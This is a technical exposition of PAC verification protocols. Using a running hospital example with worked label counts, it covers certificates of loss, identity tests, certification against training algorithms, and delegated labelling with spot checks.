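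Even when positive labels are cheap, Sabato and colleagues show that finding a near-best classifier requires paying for on the order of d·opt²/ε² negative labels in the worst case. For certification, the savings depend on the claim. The two labels that certify a threshold include only one negative, so the cost falls by half. Certifying that there is no fraud anywhere costs as much as before, because every investigation in such a population finds an honest customer.

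## Checking a written proof that no rival does better

An auditor working alone has to search for better rivals or estimate how good the best one could be. For the hospital's linear classifiers, either takes far more labels than measuring one error rate. The supplier has more labels and has probably already searched. As the helper, the supplier can write down a reason why no search would find a better rival, and the auditor can check that reason on fresh patients. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a statement a certificate of loss. If it passes the check, it proves that the best-in-class error, opt, is at least some value ℓ. The auditor also measures the audited classifier's error and subtracts ℓ to get an upper limit on its excess error.

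### A certificate for thresholds

For thresholds, a certificate consists of a share ℓ and two points a ≤ b. The helper claims that a share ℓ of the population has label 1 and lies to the left of a, and that a share ℓ has label 0 and lies at or to the right of b.

If both claims are true, every threshold has error at least ℓ. A threshold with its cut-off at a or higher gives label 0 to everything left of a, so it misclassifies all the positives there. A threshold with its cut-off below a gives label 1 to everything from b upwards, so it misclassifies all the negatives there. These cases cover every cut-off, so two measurable shares are enough to rule out infinitely many rivals.

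Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 between 0.2 and 0.23 and between 0.5 and 0.88, and 0 elsewhere. The supplier claims an error of 15% for the threshold at 0.5. This is correct, because that threshold mislabels the 3% of numbers between 0.2 and 0.23 and the 12% above 0.88. The supplier sends the certificate a = 0.59, b = 0.88 and ℓ = 12%. The positives to the left of 0.59 are the 3% between 0.2 and 0.23 and the 9% between 0.5 and 0.59, which add up to 12%. The negatives from 0.88 upwards are another 12%. So every threshold has an error of at least 12%, and the supplier's threshold has an excess error of at most 3 points. It passes at a tolerance of 5 points.

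The threshold at 0.5 is the best one, so its true excess error is zero, but no choice of a and b certifies more than 12% here, 3 points short of the full 15%. That shortfall leaves only 2 points of the tolerance to cover the sampling error in three measured rates, the error of the threshold and the two shares. If the auditor accepts when the measured error is at most 4 points above the smaller measured share, each rate has to be accurate to half a point, which takes about 96,000 labels by Hoeffding's inequality. With a 15% certificate, an accuracy of 1.25 points would be enough, which takes about 15,000.

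A certificate can be looser than this, but the helper can always certify at least half of opt. The best threshold, with cut-off t, makes two kinds of mistake, positives left of t and negatives from t upwards, which together make up opt. If both kinds are equally common, setting a and b to t certifies opt/2. If the positives left of t are more common, the helper moves a leftwards from t until the positives left of a make up exactly opt/2. The stretch between a and t must contain at least as many negatives as positives, because otherwise a threshold at a would beat the best one. The helper can therefore move b leftwards into that stretch until the negatives from b upwards also make up opt/2. If the negatives from t upwards are more common, the mirror image of this argument applies.

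Sometimes half is all the helper can get. If every label is a fair coin flip, all thresholds err on 50% of the population. The positives left of 0.5 make up only 25%, as do the negatives from 0.5 upwards, and moving the points makes one of the shares smaller. An auditor who wants to be sure of accepting honest helpers must therefore accept errors of up to about 2ℓ, and the resulting guarantee is only

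err(h) ≤ 2·opt + ε

This is the looser version of PAC verification, with α = 2. An auditor with a good certificate can ignore the factor of two and subtract ℓ directly, as in the example.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that, for a single threshold, checking the certificate takes as many labels, up to a constant factor, as finding a near-best threshold without help. Certificates become worthwhile when the class is complex and the auditor can check many certificates at once.

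### Checking a thousand certificates together

In the class of joined thresholds, each of d segments has its own cut-off, and the errors in different segments add up. A certificate for the class is therefore a list of d small certificates, one per segment, and the sum of their shares is a lower bound on opt.

Suppose d is 1,000 and the shares add up to 12%. Each segment then contributes about 0.012%, so a sample of 10,000 patients contains only one or two members of any segment. An auditor who estimated each of the 2,000 shares separately would make a small error in each. With n labels, these errors add up to on the order of √(d/n), so keeping the total below ε takes on the order of d/ε² labels, and learning a classifier from scratch takes no more than that.

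However, the auditor only needs to know whether the helper's list of shares is right. An identity test checks this by using samples to distinguish between two cases: they come from a fully described distribution, or they come from one that is far from it. The usual measure of distance is total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event.

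For joined thresholds, the auditor sorts the labelled patients into m = 2d + 1 bins: two for each segment, and one for everybody who belongs to none of the groups. Let q_j be the share that the helper claims for bin j, and N_j the number of the auditor's n patients who fall into it. A common statistic is

Z = Σ ((N_j − n·q_j)² − N_j) / (n·q_j)

Each term of Z compares the count in a bin with the count that the helper's list predicts. Chance alone makes the squared difference about as large as N_j on average, and subtracting N_j removes this, so Z averages zero when the list is right. When the list is wrong by a total variation distance of ε, Z averages at least 4nε². Z has a standard deviation of about √(2m). At n = √m/ε², a list that is wrong by ε therefore gives Z an average of at least 4√m, with a standard deviation of about 1.4√m, which puts the average at least nearly three standard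 deviations above zero.

The count grows with √m because random deviations in different bins partly cancel, whereas every false share pushes Z upwards. For 2,001 bins and ε = 5%, the formula gives about 17,900 labels. About two patients then fall into each small group, far too few to estimate its share but enough to test the list as a whole. A failed test does not show which shares are false. This simple statistic is also unreliable when some claimed shares are extremely small, and published tests correct for this.

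The protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues for joined thresholds needs only one message from the helper:

1. The helper learns a near-best classifier g and sends it with the list of certificates and their total, ℓ.
2. The auditor draws fresh random patients, measures the error of g to within ε/6, and rejects if the result is above 2ℓ + ε/3.
3. The auditor runs the identity test and rejects if the shares on the list are off by more than ε/4 in total.
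4. If neither check fails, the auditor accepts g.

If g passes step 2, its error is at most 2ℓ + ε/2. If the list passes step 3, opt is at least ℓ − ε/4. Together, these bounds imply that g's error is at most 2·opt + ε. To judge a given classifier h, an auditor runs step 2 on h instead. The helper has to send the list before the auditor draws the patients, since a helper who knew the sample could choose groups that happen to fit it.

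With the identity test that Goldwasser and colleagues use, the auditor needs on the order of √d·log(d)/ε⁶ labels. At d = 1,000 and a tolerance of ε = 5%, that is about 14 billion labels if the constant is 1, so the result matters for how the count grows with d. Goldwasser and colleagues believe a better test would replace ε⁶ with ε², and the tests behind the formula √m/ε² do depend on ε in that way.

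### Sending a map of the labels

The factor of two arises because two shares per segment are too coarse a summary. Mutreja and Shafer's 2023 protocol removes it by having the helper send enough detail for the auditor to compute the best error directly. Their protocol is for unions of k intervals, a class with VC dimension 2k. For the hospital, the intervals could be ranges of a single risk score, and the class would contain every rule that flags up to k such ranges.

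The protocol has five steps:

1. The helper cuts the line into 12k/ε cells, each with the same share of the population.
2. The helper sends the end points of the cells and, for every cell, the share of the population that lies in it with label 0 and the share that lies in it with label 1.
3. The auditor checks that the two shares of each cell add up to exactly one part in 12k/ε, and rejects if they don't.
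4. The auditor sorts fresh labelled patients by cell and label, and runs an identity test that rejects the helper's list if it is more than ε/6 from the truth.
5. The auditor treats the list as the population and computes the union of k intervals with the lowest error on it.

The last step needs no labels, because the list is fully known. It is also quick, since dynamic programming works through the cells from left to right, recording the best result for each number of intervals used so far.

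The list does not record where patients lie within a cell, so the protocol is sound only if those positions hardly matter. A union of k intervals has at most 2k end points, and it gives everyone in a cell the same label unless the cell contains one of them. Positions therefore matter in at most 2k cells. On the helper's list, these cells hold at most 2k of 12k/ε equal parts, or ε/6 of the population. The list itself may be off by ε/6, so their true share is at most ε/3. The same inaccuracy can shift the error computed from the list by another ε/6. The computed error of every union of k intervals is therefore within ε/2 of its true error, and the union with the lowest computed error has an excess error of at most ε.

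The equal weights in step 3 matter because without them a dishonest helper could put a third of all patients into one cell. That would hide everything that happens inside the cell, and a rival with an end point there might be much better than it looks.

To judge a classifier h, an auditor subtracts ε/2 from the lowest error on the list to get a lower bound on opt, and measures the error of h separately. To leave room for error in that measurement, the auditor has to run the protocol with a somewhat smaller tolerance than the one allowed for h.

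Mutreja and Shafer show that the auditor needs on the order of √k·log(1/δ)/ε^2.5 labels. The growth with k matches the lower bound of √d/ε² that holds for every class. The extra factor of 1/√ε arises because the number of cells grows as the tolerance shrinks. With 500 intervals and a tolerance of 5%, there are 120,000 cells and 240,000 shares to check. Ignoring constants and the dependence on δ, the auditor needs about 40,000 labels and learning takes about 400,000.

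A comparison with every constant set to 1 makes the protocol look better than it is. If the auditor tests 240,000 shares to a distance of ε/6, the formula √m/ε² gives about 7 million labels. The same kind of estimate gives 6.4 million for learning with a margin of ε/4, which uniform convergence requires. On these figures, the helper saves no labels at 500 intervals. At 50,000 intervals, the protocol needs about 70 million labels and learning needs about 640 million.

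An honest helper needs far more labels than the auditor. The helper also works from a sample, so the list will contain small mistakes, and the identity test reliably accepts only lists within ε/√m of the truth, up to a constant. For 240,000 shares and a tolerance of 5%, the mistakes may total only about two thousandths of a percentage point. The helper's sample must therefore be on the order of k²/ε⁴, which is 40 billion labels for 500 intervals. A test that accepted lists with larger mistakes would need nearly as many labels from the auditor as there are shares on the list. So the protocol is realistic only if the helper can get labels very easily, for example from a computer program.

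The published proof assumes that no single value on the line is common. This assumption would fail for a score with only a few possible values, or an age in whole years. Mutreja and Shafer note that the helper can list common values separately, because at most on the order of k/ε values can be common enough to matter.

### Testing only the errors that rivals can make

The identity test in that protocol is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the helper's list gives slightly too many positives in every even-numbered cell and slightly too few in every odd-numbered one. The test rejects the list if the mistakes add up to more than ε/6. But only a classifier that switches its answer from cell to cell could benefit from these mistakes, and that takes 60,000 intervals. A union of 500 intervals has almost the same error under the false list as under the true one.

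Bun and colleagues therefore compare two distributions only on a fixed family of relevant events. Their fooling distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event in the family. For an audit, the family contains one event for each classifier f in the class, which is that f gives a patient the wrong label. If two populations have a small fooling distance, every classifier in the class has nearly the same error on both, even though the populations may differ in many other ways.

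This leads to a protocol that works in principle for any class. The helper sends a complete description of the population and the classifier g that is best on it. The auditor first checks by calculation that no classifier in the class does better than g on the description. The auditor then tests the description against random labelled patients and rejects it if its fooling distance from the truth is more than ε/2. Let err′ and opt′ be the values computed from the description. If both checks pass, then

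err(g) ≤ err′(g) + ε/2 = opt′ + ε/2 ≤ opt + ε

The first inequality holds because the test compares g's error on the description with its true error. The last inequality holds because the error of the best classifier on the true population is at most ε/2 higher on the description, so opt′ is at most opt + ε/2.

Testing errors directly requires a test for labelled data, but most existing tests compare only distributions of inputs. Bun and colleagues make these tests work for labelled data by mixing real patients with patients generated from the description. The auditor first checks the overall share of positives. Then, for each item in a mixed sample, the auditor draws a label at the description's rate of positives. If the label is 1, the auditor takes a real positive patient from the labelled sample, and if it is 0, the auditor generates a negative patient from the description. If the description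 is correct, inputs in the mixture and the description have the same distribution, and any discrepancy must come from the real positives. A second mixture with the roles reversed checks the negatives. If no classifier in the class gives label 1 noticeably more or less often on either mixture than on the description, every classifier's missed positives and false alarms must be close to what the description implies. If a test for inputs takes n samples, this procedure takes 2n labels plus on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² for the share of positives.

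For unions of k intervals, *Testing Identity of Structured Distributions* (2014) had already given a suitable test, which uses on the order of √k/ε² samples, and shown that no test can do with fewer. The test first reduces the problem to checking whether a distribution is uniform. It replaces each point with the share of the described population to its left, which keeps intervals as intervals. If the description is correct, the resulting numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With this test, Bun and colleagues obtain a protocol in which the auditor needs on the order of √k·log(1/δ)/ε² labels, without the additional factor of 1/√ε.

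The table compares the label counts with all constants set to 1 and the terms for δ left out.

| Method | k = 500, ε = 5% | k = 500, ε = 1% | k = 50,000, ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from random labels, 2k/ε² | 400,000 | 10 million | 40 million |
| Testing the label shares of all cells, √k/ε^2.5 | 40,000 | 2.2 million | 400,000 |
| Testing only the errors of the class, √k/ε² | 8,900 | 220,000 | 89,000 |

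The last two rows differ in what they require of the helper. Bun and colleagues count only the auditor's labels, and ignore the length of the helper's message and the work on both sides. They suspect that efficient versions exist for concrete classes such as intervals, but do not construct one. They also assume that an honest helper knows the population exactly, whereas the helper of Mutreja and Shafer works from a sample.

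The general protocol also gives the first result of this kind for boxes. The class contains every rule that gives label 1 to the points inside at most k separate boxes, each defined by a lower and an upper limit on each of n measurements. The auditor needs on the order of k^(6/7)·logⁿ(k) labels, times a factor that depends on the tolerance and on n. This number grows more slowly than k, while the number needed for learning grows at least in proportion to k.

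The saving is only theoretical. For two measurements, k^(6/7)·log²(k) does not fall below k until k, the number of boxes, exceeds 10²⁴. The tolerance ε adds an even larger factor, because the underlying test raises 1/ε to a power on the order of n²·2^(2^(n+1)) for n measurements, which is about 1,000 when n = 2.

For an arbitrary class, the only general test of this kind estimates the error of every classifier from one sample and takes on the order of d/ε² labels, as many as learning does. No test can use far fewer labels for every class, because for some classes a helper barely reduces the number the auditor needs.

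None of these results covers the hospital's linear classifiers on 999 measurements. The interval protocol works because an interval's boundary touches only two cells. Cutting each of the 999 measurements at its midpoint already produces 2⁹⁹⁹ cells, far too many to list, and a linear boundary through the centre usually passes through all but two of them. Mutreja and Shafer suggest that their method might extend to other classes whose boundaries are short in a suitable sense. They also think the VC dimension probably does not determine how many labels an auditor with a helper needs, and they leave open which quantity does.

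### Certifying against a training algorithm

The hospital may not need a comparison with every linear classifier. Many popular training methods come with no guarantee of finding the best classifier in any class, but people use them because the results are usually good enough. A buyer could reasonably ask only that the purchased classifier be as good as what a particular method would have produced from plenty of good data. Mutreja and Shafer define verification against a named algorithm A by replacing opt with the algorithm's expected error:

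err(h) ≤ E[err(h_A)] + ε

Here h_A is the classifier that a run of A produces, and the expectation is over the randomness in the data and in the algorithm. The definition uses the expected error because an actual run would depend on data that the auditor does not have, so the auditor could not know how well that run did. Comparison with a class is the special case in which A always finds a near-best classifier in that class.

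The new benchmark can be more demanding than a guarantee that holds for all inputs. One of Mutreja and Shafer's examples is a network of contacts between people, where the task is to choose as few people as possible so that every contact involves at least one of them. A simple algorithm goes through the contacts in order and adds both people whenever neither has been chosen yet. It never chooses more than twice as many people as necessary. If the network consists of separate chains of four people, and the middle contact of each chain comes first, the algorithm chooses only the two middle people in each chain, which is the minimum. A guarantee of "at most twice the minimum" would then allow a helper to propose everybody, but a comparison with the algorithm itself limits the helper to about half of them. If nobody has more than a fixed number of contacts, the auditor needs on the order of √n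 sampled contacts for n people, compared with about n without a helper.

The benchmark can also be much weaker. If the supplier picks a bad algorithm, a bad classifier passes. The certificate implies nothing about the best-in-class error, so the auditor has to judge independently whether the algorithm is a sensible standard.

### Checking the answers behind an algorithm

Verification is most successful for statistical query algorithms, which use population statistics rather than individual patients' data. Each query returns, to within τ, the share of the population that satisfies some yes-or-no condition, and the algorithm uses the answer to choose the next query. Many standard training methods fit this description, including gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average error.

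Running such an algorithm on one's own data takes many labels, because each question may depend on the answers so far. After enough rounds, the questions may be about peculiarities of the sample, as when a supplier who sees exact test scores tunes a classifier to the test set. The best methods for answering k such questions need on the order of √k/τ² samples, and for large populations no method does substantially better.

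The questions are fixed once somebody else has answered them. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) uses this to design certificates that a supplier publishes once and any user can check. For an algorithm that makes no random choices, the certificate is the list of answers. The user runs the algorithm with these answers instead of data, which reproduces all the questions and must lead to the published classifier. The user then estimates the true answers to all the questions from a single sample and accepts if the published ones are close enough. On the order of log(k)/τ² labels are enough, because the questions depend only on the certificate and the sample cannot have influenced them.

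For a million questions and an accuracy of 5 points, √k/τ² comes to 400,000 labels if the constant is 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,500 labels are enough to measure a million shares to within 5 points when the shares are fixed in advance. The certificate takes a few bits per answer, about half a megabyte in total. The user still has to run the whole algorithm, so the method saves labels but not computing time.

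The check uses the user's own patients, and the guarantee holds for them even if the supplier trained on different ones. Suppose a supplier trains on national data and the hospital's patients are older. If the published answers are also accurate for the hospital's patients, the algorithm could properly have produced the classifier from them. If the answers are inaccurate, the hospital will reject the proof, even though the supplier did nothing wrong. An honest supplier can count on acceptance only if the two populations are the same. Ngo and Kim also show that the hospital can add enough noise to its check to hide whether any one patient's record was in the sample, with almost no extra labels.

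Algorithms that make random choices are harder to certify, because a dishonest supplier could try many random sequences and publish the run with the worst classifier. Ngo and Kim address this by computing the random choices from the earlier part of the certificate with a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure whose output looks random and can't be steered. The guarantee assumes an ideal hash function and holds only against suppliers with limited computing power. It covers algorithms that draw fresh randomness a fixed number of times.

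Mutreja and Shafer's protocol lets the auditor talk to the helper during the run, and uses an identity test to handle algorithms that ask many related questions at once. For each batch of questions, the auditor divides the population into the smallest groups that the questions can distinguish. Ten questions about whether a patient is above various ages produce eleven groups, while ten unrelated yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024. The helper reports each group's share of the population, and the auditor checks the reported shares with the identity test, then adds up shares to answer each question. With s groups, the test needs on the order of √s/τ² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because a single run may be unlucky, the auditor repeats the run many times and keeps the best result to match the algorithm's expected error. For ε = δ = 5%, the protocol prescribes about 700 runs.

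The identity test saves labels only when a batch contains a huge number of questions about relatively few groups. Suppose an algorithm divides patients into 10,000 groups and uses 100 successive batches, each with a question about every possible combination of groups. At τ = 5% and with the constant set to 1, checking each of the 2^10,000 answers per batch with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 4 million labels, while the identity test takes about 180,000. In general, the identity test needs fewer labels when the square root of the number of groups is larger than the logarithm of the number of batches. When an algorithm's questions come one at a time, Hoeffding's inequality needs fewer.

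Both approaches can count more than one run as proper, because any answer within τ of the truth is allowed. Mutreja and Shafer therefore compare the helper's result with the algorithm's expected error under the worst allowed answers. If small changes in the answers can greatly increase that error, the certificate guarantees very little, so an auditor should prefer algorithms whose results are stable.

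Comparison with a named algorithm also cannot efficiently replace comparison with the whole class. Ngo and Kim show that in protocols of this kind, certifying a classifier against a class of VC dimension d takes a number of questions that grows exponentially with √d, if τ is about equal to ε. An auditor can check k answers with on the order of log(k)/τ² labels, but certification against the class takes at least on the order of √d/ε² labels, so log(k) must be at least on the order of √d. 2^√d questions is about 3 billion for d = 1,000 and about 10³⁰ for d = 10,000.

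## Having someone else label the data and spot-checking the answers

Nobody has found a usable written proof of this kind for the hospital's linear classifiers, but the supplier can help in a cruder way, by labelling a large sample for the auditor. The auditor then searches the class for the classifier that best fits those labels, as if learning from scratch, and uses its own labels only to check whether the supplier lied.

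Goldwasser and colleagues call this query delegation. They assume that the auditor can draw unlabelled points cheaply, that every point has one fixed label, and that the helper can find the label of any point it receives. They assume nothing about how well the class fits the labels, so the best-in-class error, opt, can be large.

### The procedure

The auditor first chooses the size m of the sample it would need for learning and the number k of labels it will check.

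1. The auditor draws k random patients whose diagnosis it knows and m − k random patients whose diagnosis it doesn't know.
2. The auditor shuffles the m patients together and sends them to the helper without any diagnoses.
3. The helper returns a label for every patient.
4. The auditor compares the helper's labels with its own for the k patients it knows, and rejects if even one differs.
5. Otherwise, the auditor finds the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the helper's labels, and outputs it.

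This version suits an auditor who can get labels only for randomly drawn patients. If the auditor can choose which patients the specialist diagnoses, the auditor can instead send the helper m unlabelled patients and pick k of them for diagnosis after the helper has answered.

### Why a few hundred checks are enough

If a helper falsifies more than a share q of the labels, the probability that all k checks miss the false labels is at most exp(−qk), as in the spot checks on a single error rate. Making k = ln(2/δ)/q checks keeps this probability to at most δ/2. The number of checks does not depend on the VC dimension d, because they test only the labels, regardless of how the auditor later uses them.

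A helper who falsifies fewer labels may go undetected, but cannot change the measured errors by much. Each false label changes whether a classifier appears to be right about one patient. If a share q of the labels is false, the measured error of every classifier in the class therefore changes by at most q, whichever patients the helper lies about.

When the auditor compares two classifiers, a single false label can raise one's measured error and lower the other's. Suppose that the best classifier errs on 10% of the sample and a poor one on 12.5%. If the helper falsifies the labels of 1.25% of the patients, choosing only those whom the best classifier gets right and the poor one gets wrong, both classifiers will have a measured error of 11.25%. The auditor can then no longer tell them apart.

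To complete the proof, let t be the sampling error. If m is large enough for uniform convergence, then with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the error of every classifier on the correctly labelled sample is within t of its error on the population. Let g be the classifier that the auditor outputs and c any classifier in the class. If at most a share q of the labels is false, then

err(g) ≤ error of g on the correct labels + t
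≤ error of g on the helper's labels + t + q
≤ error of c on the helper's labels + t + q
≤ error of c on the correct labels + t + 2q
≤ err(c) + 2t + 2q

The third line holds because g makes the fewest mistakes on the helper's labels. Since c can be the best classifier in the class, the excess error of g is at most 2t + 2q. Goldwasser and colleagues set both t and q to ε/4, which brings the total to exactly ε. The proof relies on the auditor choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes, which is safe when a few labels are false. With some other learning methods, a few well-placed false labels could cause large errors.

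### The hospital's numbers

With ε = δ = 0.05, q is 1.25% and the auditor needs 296 labels of its own (4·ln(2/δ)/ε, rounded up). The helper has to label about 6.4 million patients, assuming the unspecified constant in the uniform convergence theorem is 1. The auditor can divide the tolerance differently between t and q, as long as they still add up to 2.5 percentage points.

| Share of false labels that may escape (q) | Sampling error (t) | Auditor's own labels | Patients the helper labels |
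|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 points | 738 | 2.5 million |
| 1.25% | 1.25 points | 296 | 6.4 million |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 185 | 40 million |

The auditor's figure of 296 comes from a guarantee with every constant included, while the helper's 6.4 million is only a guide to scale. The original bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which has explicit constants, requires about 780 million patients for the same sampling error. A larger constant means more labels for the helper but not for the auditor. Likewise, if the VC dimension rises from 1,000 to a million, the helper labels about a thousand times as many patients and the auditor still checks 296.

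The procedure outputs its own classifier, but the hospital wants to know whether the supplier's classifier h is close to the best in its class. The auditor can measure h on the same list of labels and compare it with the best classifier on that list. Even with an honest helper, a best-in-class h can measure up to 2t worse than the best, so the auditor accepts h if the measured gap is at most 2t. An accepted classifier then has an excess error of at most 4t + 2q, which equals the tolerance ε when t and q are both ε/6. With these settings, the auditor needs 443 labels of its own and the helper labels about 14.5 million patients.

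That is fewer labels than the 2,950 the auditor would need to measure the error of h alone by Hoeffding's inequality, even though the result compares h with every linear classifier. If h errs on 15% of patients and some linear classifier errs on 10%, the supplier has to falsify about 2.5% of the labels to make the two look equal. The chance that all 443 checks miss the false labels is about one in 75,000.

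The classifier h must be final before the supplier sees the list, unless h belongs to the class. Uniform convergence covers every member of the class, including one that the supplier chose after studying the list, but not an outside classifier that the supplier has tuned to those patients.

### Shorter messages

Sending 6.4 million patient records takes about 13 gigabytes at two bytes for each of the 999 measurements. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a way to shorten the auditor's message when a computer can generate the points. It uses a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random.

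Suppose points are strings of random bits. For each point whose label it knows, the auditor picks a seed and a secret position. The seed expands into a sequence of steps, and the auditor computes the starting point from which those steps reach the known point at the secret position. It sends the helper only the starting point and the seed, and the helper follows the steps and labels every point along the way.

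For example, suppose each point has four bits and each step flips the bits marked 1. The known point is 1011, the steps are 0110, 1100 and 0011, and the secret position is after the second step. The auditor undoes the first two steps to get 0001 and sends it as the starting point. The helper reconstructs 0001, 0111, 1011 and 1000, and has to label all four. If the known point had been 0111 and the secret position after the first step, the auditor would have sent the same message. The helper therefore learns nothing about which point the auditor can check, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of how the generator works.

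With the hospital's numbers, the auditor would send 296 pairs of starting points and seeds, about 0.6 megabytes, and each pair would expand into a sequence of about 21,700 points. The helper gains nothing by concentrating its lies in a few sequences, because a given number of lies is most likely to go undetected when spread evenly. Its reply still needs one bit per point, or 0.8 megabytes.

For the auditor's search, the generator must be good enough that the best classifier on the generated points is also near-best on the population. The hospital cannot use this method because a generator cannot produce blood samples. The method suits problems where a program or laboratory can label any input and the population has a known form that a computer can sample from.

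### One published answer that anyone can check

The helper can also label the data once for all future auditors. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a public source of randomness that gives everyone the same m random unlabelled points, and the helper publishes a label for each. Any auditor can later reconstruct the points, choose k at random, find their labels independently and compare them with the published ones. If they all match, the auditor searches the class using the published labels. The number of checks is again 4·ln(2/δ)/ε, but they must now be label queries on chosen points, because the points have to come from the list.

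The published labels do not depend on the class, so different auditors can use them to compare different classifiers with different classes, provided that each class is simple enough for the sample size. However, an unlucky draw of unrepresentative points would mislead all the auditors.

A labeler who lies is more likely to be caught when more auditors check. If 0.1% of the labels are false, a single auditor who makes 296 checks finds a false one only about a quarter of the time. Ten such auditors, choosing their checks independently, find at least one about 95% of the time. If the labels are fixed, the first auditor to find a false one can show it to the others, who can each confirm it with a single label.

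### When the helper also does the search

Delegation saves the auditor labels but no computing time, since the auditor still has to find the best classifier on millions of points. For many classes, every known method of finding it exactly can take exponential time. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that general methods for checking another party's computation might help. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows how to combine such methods with delegated labeling for any finite class.

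The helper returns the labels and a classifier that it claims is nearly the best on them. The auditor checks its hidden labels as before. The helper must then prove that no classifier in the class makes noticeably fewer mistakes on the list than the proposed one. This claim concerns a calculation on data the auditor already holds, which runs every classifier in the class on every point, counts the mistakes and compares the lowest count with that of the proposed classifier. The calculation takes an enormous number of operations, but most of them can run in parallel, so it has few successive stages.

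For calculations of that shape, the auditor can use a protocol that Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2015. The helper states the final result, and the auditor uses random questions to reduce this claim to one about the stage before it, repeating the process until the claim is about the input. The auditor has the input, so it can check this last claim directly. If the final result is wrong, each run has at least a one-half chance of ending in a false claim about the input, which the auditor will catch. Six runs reduce the chance of missing a false result to below 2.5%.

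In this protocol, the auditor needs 8·ln(2/δ)/ε labels of its own, or 591 at the hospital. The number is twice as large because the proposed classifier only has to be within ε/4 of the best on the list. This uses up part of the tolerance, so the auditor has to catch lies on a share of ε/8 of the points instead of ε/4. The auditor's computing time grows with the size of the list and with some power of the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class.

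But the honest helper has to carry out the full calculation. If a linear classifier on 999 measurements stores each of its 1,000 numbers in 16 bits, the class contains 2^16,000 (about 10^4,800) classifiers. No computer could run them all, so a supplier could not obtain a certificate this way even for an excellent classifier. Gur and colleagues present the result as a warning about the definition of PAC verification. If the honest helper is allowed unlimited computing power, a few labels are enough for every finite class, and the question of which classes are easy to verify becomes trivial.

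The protocol could still be useful for classes of moderate size. Suppose the measurements are 1,000 yes-or-no answers and the class contains every rule that depends on only three of them. There are at most 43 billion such rules, and the VC dimension is at most 35, because a class needs at least 2^d classifiers to shatter d points. With the constant set to 1, a list of about 250,000 points is enough, and trying all the rules on it takes about 10^16 evaluations. A company with a data centre could run these evaluations so that the auditor would not have to, although proving the result would add to the company's work.

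Gur and colleagues also give a version in which the auditor labels the whole list itself, and the helper only searches and proves that it searched correctly. This version does not require fixed labels, because the helper supplies none, but the auditor needs as many labels as it would for learning.

### Why the lower bound does not apply

Mutreja and Shafer proved that, for every class, the auditor needs on the order of √d/ε² random labels, even with an all-knowing helper. For the hospital, their proof gives a minimum of about 3,000. The counts of 296 and 591 can be lower because the theorem applies to protocols that work on every population, including those with noisy labels, while delegation only has to work when labels are fixed.

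In the coin-flip population from the theorem's proof, an honest helper who labels the auditor's patients can only flip new coins. Each label matches the auditor's with probability one half, so the helper passes all 296 checks with probability 2^−296, and the auditor almost certainly rejects the helper.

Allowing some mismatches does not solve the problem. In the leaning population, where each type of patient has a hidden favoured label, a dishonest helper can also answer with coin flips. Each flip has a 50% chance of matching the auditor's label, whichever way the patients lean. The number of mismatches therefore has the same distribution in both cases, so no limit on mismatches can distinguish the honest helper from the dishonest one.

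Whether labels are fixed depends partly on what the auditor sends the helper. If it sends only the 999 measurements, two patients with identical measurements may have different diagnoses, so the labels are noisy. If it sends stored blood samples or patient numbers, the helper can examine the same person as the auditor's specialist, and that person either has the disease or does not, so the label is fixed. Each point is then a patient instead of a list of measurements. The classifiers ignore the patient's identity, so the VC dimension and the best-in-class error stay the same.

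In the leaning population, this change makes the helper's imitation detectable. Suppose 55% of the patients of each type have the favoured label. To make the types look balanced, the helper must falsify the diagnoses of 5% of all patients, and 296 checks miss this less than once in a million times. An auditor without a helper gains nothing from sending identities, because it hardly ever draws the same patient twice, so it still needs on the order of √d/ε² labels.

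This trick is not always available. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using PAC verification to check genetic studies, such as a finding that no variant on some chromosome is associated with a disease. The label records whether a person has the disease, which can rarely be determined from their genome. The original researchers would have to find out whether the people the auditor recruited have the disease, or their labels would be noisy guesses.

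Goldwasser and colleagues describe classes for which a helper saves almost nothing, and labels are fixed in these classes too. The auditor doesn't know how common each point is, and can't learn this from a helper's labels. Delegation meets the bound of order d because it uses at least d unlabelled points, from which the auditor can learn which points are common. It therefore reduces only the number of labels the auditor needs.

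### What defeats the scheme

Even rare disagreement between honest parties can make an honest helper fail the audit. If the helper's specialists and the auditor's disagree on 1% of patients, an honest helper passes all 296 checks only about 5% of the time. For an honest helper to pass 95% of the time, they can disagree on at most about one patient in 5,800. The auditor can tolerate some mismatches, as it can when it verifies a single error rate, but it then needs more labels. By a normal approximation, with q still at 1.25%, it needs about 2,250 checks if honest parties disagree on 0.5% of patients and about 27,000 if they disagree on 1%. Once they disagree on 2.5%, the possible lies alone use up the whole tolerance of 5 points.

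The auditor can sometimes settle the labels by definition. If both parties agree that the label is the output of a particular program, or the verdict already stored in a particular archive, they can't honestly disagree about what it is. The certificate then shows how well the classifier reproduces the program's output or the archive's verdicts, including any errors in them.

Goldwasser and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a helper with more reliable data than the auditor's could be useful. Couteau and colleagues describe September 2026 work by Noga Amit, Guy Rothblum and Shafi Goldwasser on proofs in which each party sees the data through its own random noise. If the honest helper's data are noise-free and the noise rate is known, such proofs exist for every problem that parallel computers can solve quickly. If the honest helper's data are noisy or the noise rate is unknown, then under a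 standard cryptographic assumption some fairly simple problems have no such proof.

The scheme also fails if the helper can tell which patients the auditor might check. Suppose all the auditor's diagnosed patients come from last year's records and the other patients come from this year's. A helper who notices can label last year's patients honestly and lie about this year's without risk. Recognising even a few percent of the unchecked patients is enough if the classifier and its best rival disagree about them, since falsifying 2.5% of the labels can hide a 5-point gap.

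Reusing labelled patients creates the same weakness. If the auditor hides the same 296 patients among a new batch of unlabelled ones in a second audit, the helper can find them by comparing the two lists. The auditor can avoid both problems by choosing which patients to check only after the helper has answered, because the helper then can't tell which answers will be checked.

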